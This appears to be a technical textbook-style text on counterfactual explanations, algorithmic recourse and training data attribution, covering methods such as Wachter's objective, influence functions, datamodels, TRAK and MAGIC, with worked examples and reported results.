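Many later methods build on a definition from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Developers train a neural network by holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input:

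$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $y'$ is the desired output. The first term penalises a changed input $x'$ whose output misses $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the original input $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. If $\lambda$ is small, the search can stay close to $x$ without reaching $y'$, so the algorithm solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough. The search can also get stuck at a solution that no small adjustment improves. With the lender's model it would get stuck immediately, because the model's output is flat around 35. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

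The distance $d$ determines which change counts as smallest. They suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a given change cheaper in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

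The choice of distance measure made a large difference for a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The search looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, it set race to values such as −0.3, although only 0 and 1 are meaningful. Restricting race to those two values led to grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, because a large change in grades was numerically smaller than a modest change in exam scores. The weighted distance left the grade averages unchanged. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5.

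That answer shows that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged would not show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one way to alter the output, and other ways may involve changing race.

### Which changes are worth suggesting

Researchers have since added constraints to the search. Some methods change as few features as possible, even if each change is larger. Others require plausibility, which usually means the changed input must resemble the training data. Actionability constraints exclude changes that a person can't make, such as becoming younger. Diversity constraints require several explanations that involve different features, since someone who can't raise their income may be able to borrow less.

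These constraints can conflict with the aim of giving everyone an explanation. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that requiring actionability may leave no explanation to give. If a model refuses everyone under 25, a 22-year-old can only wait, but an explanation that mentions age would still tell them why they were refused.

### Removing evidence until the decision changes

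In 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost published a method, now known as the evidence counterfactual, that searches for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling the page "adult". The search varies which words are removed, but always treats a removed word as absent.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) extends this to features of any kind by replacing removed values with a chosen default, such as the average. A set of features explains a decision if replacing all of them changes the decision but replacing only some of them does not.

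They also argue that importance scores don't explain decisions. One reason is that a decision depends only on whether a number reaches a threshold. Suppose a system's decision is yes when $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$ is at least 1, where each feature equals 1 if present and 0 if removed. When all three features are present, their Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so the third looks most important. But it never affects the decision, because it adds to the total only when another feature has already brought the total to at least 1.

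Computing the scores for the decision itself corrects this example, but a single average per feature still hides how the features combine. These three systems all say yes when the three features are present, and all have the same scores:

| When the system says yes | Shapley values for the decision | What to remove to get a no |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 or feature 2 is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Features 1 and 2 together |
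| Features 1 and 2 are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Either feature 1 or feature 2 |
| Only feature 1, only feature 2, or all three are present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Any one of the three |

In the last system, removing feature 3 reverses the decision even though the feature's score is zero. Its effect is positive in some orders of arrival and negative in others, and these effects cancel out in the score.

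Fernández-Loría and colleagues found something similar in real loan data from LendingClub. They simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. One refused applicant could have got a loan by either asking for an average amount or having an average income. When they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both. The Shapley values for the two features were both 0.5 at either cutoff.

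I think this is a good argument against using importance scores as advice on how to reverse a decision, but the alternative can produce many explanations, and they depend on how feature values are removed. When all 12 features could change and removed values were replaced with the average, the same applicant had 15 explanations. Replacing each value with the one expected of a similar approved applicant left only one explanation, an income $32,926 below expectation.

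### Nine axioms and five kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation can describe a single case or state a rule that covers many inputs. Amgoud and Cooper sort the possibilities using nine axioms, which are properties one might want from a method for explaining classifications. They assume that each feature has finitely many values.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
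| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the input has |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by every input with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Changing exactly these values, to anything else, alters the decision |
| Novelty | The explanation contains only values that the input lacks |
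| Strong validity | No input with these values gets the original decision |
| Weak validity | Putting these values into the input alters the decision |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible. All seven include success, because a method that never returned an explanation would satisfy the other eight axioms. Some conflicts follow directly from the definitions. For example, success, feasibility and weak validity are incompatible because putting an input's own values back into it can't alter the decision. Similarly, the values in a non-empty explanation can't all be in the input and all be absent from it. Equivalence, success and non-triviality also conflict once either feasibility or novelty is required, because inputs with the same decision may have no suitable values in common.

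The remaining conflicts arise because some models do not allow strong guarantees. Amgoud and Cooper use a classifier that picks an outing for a friend. It chooses the beach in hot weather, the mountains in mild weather if the friend likes climbing or in freezing weather if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so it chooses the cinema. If only one feature changes, hot weather or a love of skiing would alter the choice, but mild weather or a love of climbing would not. Changing both features doesn't guarantee a different outing either, since a skier in mild weather also goes to the cinema. No explanation of this choice can therefore satisfy both feasibility and sceptical validity. For similar reasons, success is incompatible with coreness and non-triviality, and with novelty and strong validity.

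The axioms that can be combined yield five types of explanation:

| Type | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every input with this decision has | Beach: hot weather |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Values of this input that can't change without altering the decision, if the rest stays fixed | Mild weather and climbing, so mountains: mild weather |
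| Global sufficient reason | Values that rule out this decision for any input | Cinema: hot weather |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Values that rule out the decision for any input, all of them new to this one | Freezing weather and reading, so cinema: hot weather |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that alter the decision for this input | Freezing weather and reading, so cinema: skiing |

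Nearly all existing methods, including Wachter and colleagues' method, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These always exist unless constraints such as actionability exclude them, but they don't justify conclusions about other inputs. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons would suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. This seems doubtful for numerical features. The applicant's income of 35 is not a sceptical necessary reason for the refusal, because an income of 34 would also lead to refusal, and most features with a threshold will have the same problem.

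### How hard the search is

Finding the smallest change that alters a decision can be much harder than checking that a proposed change works, which takes one run of the model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results by model type. Fast algorithms exist for single decision trees, linear classifiers and monotonic models, whose output never falls when a feature rises. For neural networks with the common ReLU activation, and for most ensembles of models, the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even for a linear classifier, the problem becomes hard if a neural network determines which inputs count as plausible.

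Artelt and colleagues prove that finding a change close to the smallest is also hard. Let $n$ be the size of the model and $p$ any polynomial. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution whose penalty, on a version of Wachter's objective with fixed $\lambda$, is within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the lowest possible. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no inputs. The proofs use 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A model can encode a 3-SAT problem so that only a solution to it produces the desired output. Finding any counterfactual for that model, even a distant one, then requires solving the problem.

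These are worst-case results, and the new proofs don't cover continuous features such as income. In practice, developers use heuristics that often find a useful change but don't guarantee that it is the smallest. Artelt and colleagues recommend accepting this limitation for many applications. An applicant told "you would need 10 thousand more" should then understand that this amount would be enough, but a smaller one might be too.

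### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. DeepFool, an algorithm for producing adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model classify it differently. Wachter and colleagues call adversarial examples counterfactuals by another name, and the same optimisation techniques work for both.

The results look different because the usual attacks spread tiny changes over many pixels. A person often can't see the changes, and the altered image seems to lie slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual explanation should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as being close to the original.

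An adversarial change is still a correct answer to the question of which input change would alter the model's decision. If altering a few hundred pixels by an invisible amount changes a diagnosis from "pneumonia" to "healthy", the developers need to know. A plausibility constraint makes explanations more useful to people affected by the model's decisions, but it would filter out this change and so can hide faults from developers.

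### From a changed input to an action

Researchers call advice on how to obtain a better decision algorithmic recourse. A changed input isn't yet advice, because changing one thing in the world often changes others. Suppose that a lender's score is income plus savings, and that an applicant needs 6 more points. If only the income entry changes, it has to rise by 6. But suppose that each extra unit of income also adds half a unit of savings. Then

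$$\Delta \text{score} = \Delta \text{income} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta \text{income} = 1.5 \times \Delta \text{income},$$

and a rise of 4 is enough, because savings rise by 2.

An applicant who aimed for 6 would do more than necessary. The recommended increase can also be too small. If the better-paid job were in an expensive city, and each extra unit of income reduced savings by half a unit, earning 6 more would add only 3 points. The applicant would need to earn 12 more, so following the advice would lead to another refusal.

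Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues proposed causal recourse to address this. It searches over actions instead of inputs, and uses a causal model to predict how each action would affect all the features. Wachter and colleagues had avoided causal models, partly because accurate ones are hard to build. They also wanted explanations to help people find errors in their records. If the lender has recorded the applicant's income wrongly, correcting it doesn't change the recorded savings, so 6 is the right answer.

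### Improving and gaming

Causal recourse still aims only at the model's approval. Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup proposed improvement-focused recourse, which aims to make the applicant qualified. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare the approaches. Each looks for the cheapest change that meets its condition:

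$$f(x') = 1 \qquad \text{(counterfactual explanation)}$$
$$P\big(f(X^p) = 1 \mid x, do(a)\big) \geq t \qquad \text{(causal recourse)}$$
$$P\big(L^p = 1 \mid x, do(a)\big) \geq t \qquad \text{(improvement-focused recourse)}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $X^p$ the applicant's features afterwards, $L^p$ whether the applicant is then qualified, and $t$ the required probability of success.

In one example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for the degree makes someone a better programmer. GitHub activity is mostly a result of being one, and software can fake it with automatic daily updates. Both could get an applicant an interview, but a counterfactual explanation or causal recourse may recommend faking activity because it takes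 little effort. Improvement-focused recourse won't recommend it, because it doesn't improve the applicant's skill.

Improvement-focused recourse requires knowing what causes qualification as well as how the features affect one another. It also relies on the model being accurate, because an inaccurate model may reject someone who has become qualified.

### When the model changes

Following advice takes time, and the lender may have retrained its model by the time the applicant returns. Suppose someone raises their income to 37, gets the loan and defaults. When the lender retrains the model with this record added, the line between refusal and approval moves from 36.5 to 38.5, halfway between 37 and 40, so the lender refuses the next person who follows the same advice. Randomness in retraining can also invalidate advice, even when the data stay the same.

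König and colleagues study cases where the advice itself causes the change. If many applicants fake GitHub activity, it stops predicting skill, and a retrained model will ignore it. They tested the methods on five kinds of simulated data and on a model of college grades fitted to real data. They made the effects of qualification easier to change than its causes, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing the effects. On the college data, the acceptance rate of people who followed this advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates didn't fall in any setting. Because the setup favoured advice to change effects, the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often ordinary advice fails.

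Advice to change a cause can also fail. In another of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the company rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people tend to lack autonomy, a trait that isn't among the model's inputs. If they all get degrees, only about 18% become qualified, but their recorded features look like those of earlier graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree and GitHub activity. Improvement-focused recourse would not have recommended the degree to them if it required at least a 50% chance of becoming qualified.

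Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study linear predictors in a cycle where people respond to the model, developers retrain it, and people respond again. They prove that the cycle settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. In their experiments, accounting for causal effects produced models that gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect the true outcome.

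Another approach is to ask applicants for a larger change, so that the advice still works after most model updates. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, find that this has a social downside because it pushes people towards inputs where favourable outcomes clearly dominate in the training data, and these typically reflect how the majority behaves. On most of the datasets they tested, when advice survived more updates, groups also differed more in the burden of recourse, which combines the effort recourse requires with how often the model rejects the group.

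They propose that developers share the burden by training several equally good models and deploying the one that honours the most advice. If a randomly chosen model would approve an applicant with probability $p$, then the probability that at least one of $k$ independently chosen models would do so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and three models, this is 87.5%. But the formula applies to one applicant, and the developers can deploy only one model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models kept more of the advice valid, though not always all of it.

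When places are limited, advice on how to get accepted can fail even if the model never changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* describes four people who apply for two places. The two who miss out improve their scores and reapply, but a stronger newcomer also applies, and one of the two is rejected again. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes choosing who receives advice and what score each person should aim for, while accounting for how much the advice will raise the threshold. Giving people individual targets can make the advice more reliable, but following it then takes more effort.

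## Removing a training example

Adding one record to the training data can change which loan applications a model approves, so earlier advice to an applicant may no longer work. To find out how a training example affects a model, researchers delete the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs.

### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect of a training example $z$ on the output for an input $x$ is

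$$A(D \setminus z, H, s)(x) - A(D, H, s)(x),$$

where $D \setminus z$ is the training data without $z$. For the applicant earning 35, the record at 33 has an effect of 1 and the other four records have an effect of 0. With larger models, one example rarely changes a decision, so researchers usually track a continuous output such as the loss on $x$.

Measuring the effect of every training example requires retraining the model once per example. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained small image classifiers on half of these images, taking 17 seconds per classifier. Even at that speed, deleting every image in turn would take one graphics processor almost ten days. The same procedure is infeasible for a language model that takes weeks to train.

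### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They calculate how the model would respond to a tiny change in the example's weight, then extrapolate to full deletion. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

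Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $L(z, \theta)$ its loss on example $z$, and $R(\theta)$ its average loss over $n$ training examples. Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$. The gradient is zero there, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

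Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in the weights and expand around $\hat\theta$ to first order:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \big[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\big]\Delta \approx 0.$$

The matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2 R$ is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first term is zero. The term containing $\epsilon \Delta$ is a product of two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. This leaves

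$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon \, \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting $\Delta$ by the gradient of the loss on $x$ gives the estimated change in that loss:

$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla L(x, \hat\theta)^\top \, \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fitted to the data 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 8. The second derivative of the loss is 1, and the gradient for the example 20 is $8 - 20 = -12$, so the estimated change from deleting 20 is $-12/5 = -2.4$. The mean of the remaining data is 5, so the actual change is $-3$.

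The dropped term accounts for the whole difference. Deleting 20 also removes a fifth of the curvature, which falls from 1 to 0.8. Dividing by the new curvature gives the true change, $-2.4 / 0.8 = -3$. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the error is 20% with five numbers and 0.1% with a thousand.

According to the formula, an example has a large influence if the model fits it badly and the other examples do little to limit its effect on the weights. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of this resistance from the other examples. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so iterative algorithms compute the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient for $x$ without writing out the matrix. This slow step is done only once to rank the whole training set, because each training example then needs only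 its own gradient and one dot product.

Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86. For the network, though, they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting from scratch, which later turned out to matter.

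They also showed how the estimates can help with debugging. Their data on 20,000 diabetic patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the four children left were readmitted patients. A model trained on this data wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. The cause was hard to find from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

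### What influence functions estimate in a deep network

The derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum. A deep network can have many equally good minima, and the starting weights help determine which one it reaches, so retraining from scratch may reach a different one even if the deleted example had little effect. Developers also often stop training before it reaches any minimum. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers add a damping constant $\lambda$ to it, which also penalises any move away from the current weights.

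Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these departures contributes to the gap between influence estimates and retraining. They separated five sources:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the estimate describes a change from the finished weights.
- Damping holds the weights near their current values.
- Training stopped early, so retraining to a minimum mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of more training.
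- The estimate is linear, while the true response curves.
- The algorithm that stands in for the inverse Hessian is inexact.

On every task, the errors from linearity and the inexact algorithm were small, and the other sources accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the weights at which training stopped, the PBRF for deleting $z$ is

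$$\arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \; - \; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 .$$

The term $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. So the PBRF takes the finished model and raises its loss on $z$, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were.

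The five numbers show why the PBRF might be sensible to measure. Suppose training stopped at 7, on its way to 8. Retraining to the end without the 20 gives 5, a change of $-2$, which combines $-3$ from the deletion with $+1$ from finishing the training. The PBRF without damping gives 3.75, a change of $-3.25$, which is much closer to the $-3$ from the deletion alone.

To compare the two targets, Bae and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives rank correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss.

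| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation near zero could easily be off by 0.2, but the contrast between the first and last columns appears in all five networks.

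Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can replace leave-one-out retraining for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. This seems right for debugging an existing model, but the PBRF is less useful to someone who wants to know what a model would have been like without a certain document in its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, also reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

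*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as a way to drop the unrealistic assumptions, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it as the quantity to estimate for language models. High influence scores for a large language model therefore don't show that retraining without the top-ranked documents would change its output.

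### Retraining noise

Retraining is noisy, so even perfect estimates of each example's average effect could correlate poorly with the results of actual retraining. Suppose the output varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and deleting an example shifts the average output by $\delta$. For the shift to be twice its standard error, one needs about $8(\sigma/\delta)^2$ models trained with the example and as many without it. If $\delta$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, that is 80,000 models of each kind.

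Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that leave-one-out comparisons are noisy but still valid. They propose predicting how a deletion changes the whole distribution of models that training might produce, because a deletion can change the spread of outputs as well as the average. In a small regression task, deleting one example moved the average prediction most, but deleting a different one changed the distribution most. The second deletion moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick examples whose deletion they predicted would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

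Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without assuming a unique minimum. Differentiating through each training step shows how the model's final parameters depend on the weight given to a training example. They prove that this derivative converges to the influence function as training continues, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof requires certain conditions, including step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and parameters that settle in a local minimum. In a test on a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the derivative and the influence function reached about 90% late in training.

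This is compatible with the poor correlations that Bae and colleagues found. An influence function may roughly predict how deleting an example shifts the distribution of trained models, but fail to predict the result of any single retraining. However, the experiments used small networks, and large language models are rarely trained until they reach a minimum of the loss. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies a related distributional method to large language models without computing the Hessian.

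### Removing groups of examples

Deleting many examples at once usually has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from noise. It can also reveal effects that single deletions miss. For an applicant who earns 25, deleting either the record at 20 or the record at 33 alone leaves the refusal in place, but deleting both produces an approval.

There are far too many groups to test them all, so Ilyas and colleagues train models on a random sample of them and fit a simple function to the results. For each input $x$, this function is a datamodel. They draw a random half of the training set, train a network on it, and record the network's margin on $x$, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. After many repetitions, they fit

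$$\text{margin on } x \;\approx\; w_0 + \sum_{j \in S'} w_j ,$$

where $S'$ is the set of examples used in training. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training images have no bearing on a given prediction.

For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, and another 2.85 million on subsets of other sizes. For a dataset of satellite images, they used 150,000 random halves. A machine with eight graphics processors trained about 40,000 of the CIFAR-10 networks a day, so it would need just over a week to train 300,000. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of predictions to be explained, because every network can be run on every image. The same 300,000 networks yielded datamodels for all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10.

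To check the fit, they drew new random halves of the training data, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. These averages had a correlation above 0.99 with the datamodels' predictions. So a sum of separate contributions from the training examples predicts the average margin very well for random halves of the data, even though training a network is highly non-linear.

In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues deleted between 10 and 1,280 images at a time from the full training set, using five different rules to choose them. One rule chose the images with the highest datamodel weights, and another chose those that a pretrained network represented most similarly to $x$. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. These figures pool small and large deletions, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, since deleting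 1,280 images generally has a larger effect than deleting 10. They are still good evidence that datamodels work outside the conditions in which they were fitted.

The datamodels also showed that some predictions depend on few training images. For about half of 300 random test images, deleting 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth of them, deleting fewer than 40 was enough, while the best alternative method for choosing deletions needed more than 600 to get the same share misclassified. Ilyas and colleagues retrained networks without the chosen images and confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300. Changing labels was more effective than deleting images, and 35 wrong labels were enough for half of the test images.

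### Data Shapley and TRAK

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training examples, so it averages an example's effect over subsets of every size. A leave-one-out effect uses only the largest subset, which contains every other example.

The lender has only five records, so both can be calculated exactly. The table below gives the scores for the applicant earning 35 and also includes the linear fit described earlier. Each score is what a record's presence adds to the output, so the leave-one-out effects have the opposite sign from before.

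| Record | Leave-one-out | Linear fit | Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, defaulted | 0 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 33, defaulted | −1 | −0.81 | −0.72 |
| 40, repaid | 0 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 48, repaid | 0 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 60, repaid | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Data Shapley gives the record at 60 a score of 0.20 because that record would decide the case if it were the lender's only one. The lender has four others, all closer to the applicant, so deleting this one changes nothing. Such scores add up to the total effect of the dataset, so they suit a buyer who wants to divide a payment among data suppliers, but they are a poor guide to what a particular deletion would do. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, so in practice researchers approximate them.

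TRAK has the same goal as datamodels but needs far fewer trained models. It replaces the network with a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the learning problem convex, so it has the kind of minimum that the influence formula requires. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections to save memory and averages its scores over several trained networks to reduce noise. However, its accuracy depends on how well the linear model approximates the network.

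### Differentiating through the training run

Datamodels and TRAK describe the average model that a training procedure would produce, but a developer may want to know how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes this question precise by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. The model's output then depends only on the weight given to each training example, so retraining adds no noise.

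MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of the output with respect to each training example's weight. Training is a sequence of small updates, so the algorithm can use the chain rule. It starts with the gradient of the output at the model's final parameters and works backwards through the updates. At each update, it records how the examples in that batch affected the output, then carries the gradient back to the previous update. This requires the model's state at every step. Storing all of these states would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves a few checkpoints and reruns the training between them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced this technique and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

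The derivative is exact, but MAGIC still extrapolates linearly from it. For the mean of the five numbers, it would give $-2.4$, the same as the influence function.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing actual with predicted losses. They report the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between actual and predicted losses across many such removals, averaged over test inputs. With 1% of the data removed, the score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. There the score was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more of the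 data, up to 20%.

Part of MAGIC's advantage over the earlier methods comes from the test, which measures how well a method predicts the result of one fixed sequence of random choices. TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an efficient approximation to the Hessian) don't try to predict this. Still, anyone who wants average effects can run MAGIC with several seeds and average the results. A score for random removals also doesn't directly show how well MAGIC predicts the effect of deleting one chosen example, which may be tiny.

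MAGIC works only if small changes in the data weights lead to well-behaved changes in the result, and many standard training procedures need modification to meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the method then can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps. Explaining each output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. MAGIC therefore needs less computation than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single output, but much more for thousands.

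In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation by tracing weighted combinations of outputs instead of one output at a time, so each backward pass through training provides some information about every output. They compared their predictions with the results of 300 retrained models at each removal size. The table shows scores for 500 outputs with 1% of the data removed. The reduced versions use SPELL, the better of their two methods for predicting the results of retraining.

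| Model | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, 10 million parameters | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Language model, 92 million parameters | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes thus preserves only about half of the agreement. It also saves somewhat less computation than the reduction in passes suggests, because each pass needs an additional forward calculation through training. Their other method, MAGE, recovers the overall table of influences with a smaller error but predicts retraining less well. This can happen because the overall error mostly reflects outputs with large influences, while the score for predicting retraining counts every output equally.

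All of these language-model tests removed fine-tuning data. They don't show how well the methods would predict the effect of removing documents from the pretraining data, the source of most of a language model's knowledge.

### Tracing a fact to its source

Another way to test a data attribution method is to teach a model something new and check whether the method finds the documents the model learned it from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. Some of the facts were about made-up functions that always return the same value. Since the functions didn't exist before, only the fine-tuning documents could explain a correct answer. For each fact, the researchers counted how many of the $N$ documents that taught it were among the method's $N$ highest-ranked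 documents.

TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45% with the same increase. When Yu and colleagues then added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK's success rate dropped to almost zero. BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout.

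They trace much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a word probability $p$, the usual gradient contains the factor $1 - p$. A model that has learned a fact well predicts the crucial word with probability near 1, so that word contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Averaging over all the words obscures even that small contribution. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. Across six methods, this raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

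A method can find the right documents without predicting the effect of deleting them, so they also ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts. They deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight different seeds, and measured how far its accuracy fell. At the largest deletion size, removing the factor increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top ten words made little difference here, so the correction to the loss seems to be the more general improvement. The main set of attribution runs took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

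### Influence, resemblance and support

Yu and colleagues treat the low scores with 50 documents per fact as failures, which is right if the goal is to find sources. But if 49 other documents teach the same fact, deleting one should barely change the answer, so a leave-one-out score near zero is correct. BM25 succeeds by finding text that supports the answer, whether or not that text had any effect on the answer. It never uses the model, so it would rank the documents identically for a model that had learned nothing from them.

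The training examples that most influence a prediction are not always those that most resemble the input. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish. For a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel, the influential training images were those that looked most like the photograph. For a neural network, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. In a separate test with handwritten digits, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

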